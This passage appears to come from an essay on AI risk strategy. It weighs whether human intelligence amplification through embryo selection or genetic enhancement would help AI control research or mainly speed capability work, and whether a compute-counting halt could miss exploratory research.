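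Intelligence amplification may not speed up research on capability and control equally. Many people can work on capability at once, and one success quickly suggests others. This is less true of control research, so it might benefit mainly from a small number of extraordinary thinkers. If so, the kind of amplification matters. Selecting among a few embryos gives an average gain of several IQ points and would mostly produce more people good enough to work at an AI company. Only stronger methods, which don't yet exist, would produce many of the extraordinary thinkers that control research may need.

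Greater intelligence may also do little to improve judgment. A three-year-old with an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control would be dangerous. One commenter notes that almost none of the millions of extremely intelligent people alive today work on the risks of AI. The staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were intelligent enough to see the danger, but their companies went on competing. Pay, status and rivalry would tempt enhanced people too. The author replies that wisdom and better institutions are also hard intellectual problems, and that people with the right temperament would achieve more if they were more intelligent. Bostrom would combine genetic enhancement with reforms that improve collective wisdom. That at least addresses the right weakness, but nobody can reliably measure wisdom, let alone select for it.

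An effective halt would remove much of this danger, because enhanced researchers could not legally train large models. But *HIA and X-risk part 2* distinguishes large training runs, which need data centers that inspectors can find, from exploratory research, which people can do with ordinary computers and conversation. Exploratory research depends more on difficult ideas, so cleverer people would speed it up more. If the halt relied mainly on counting chips, enhanced researchers would contribute most to the AI research that inspectors were least able to detect.
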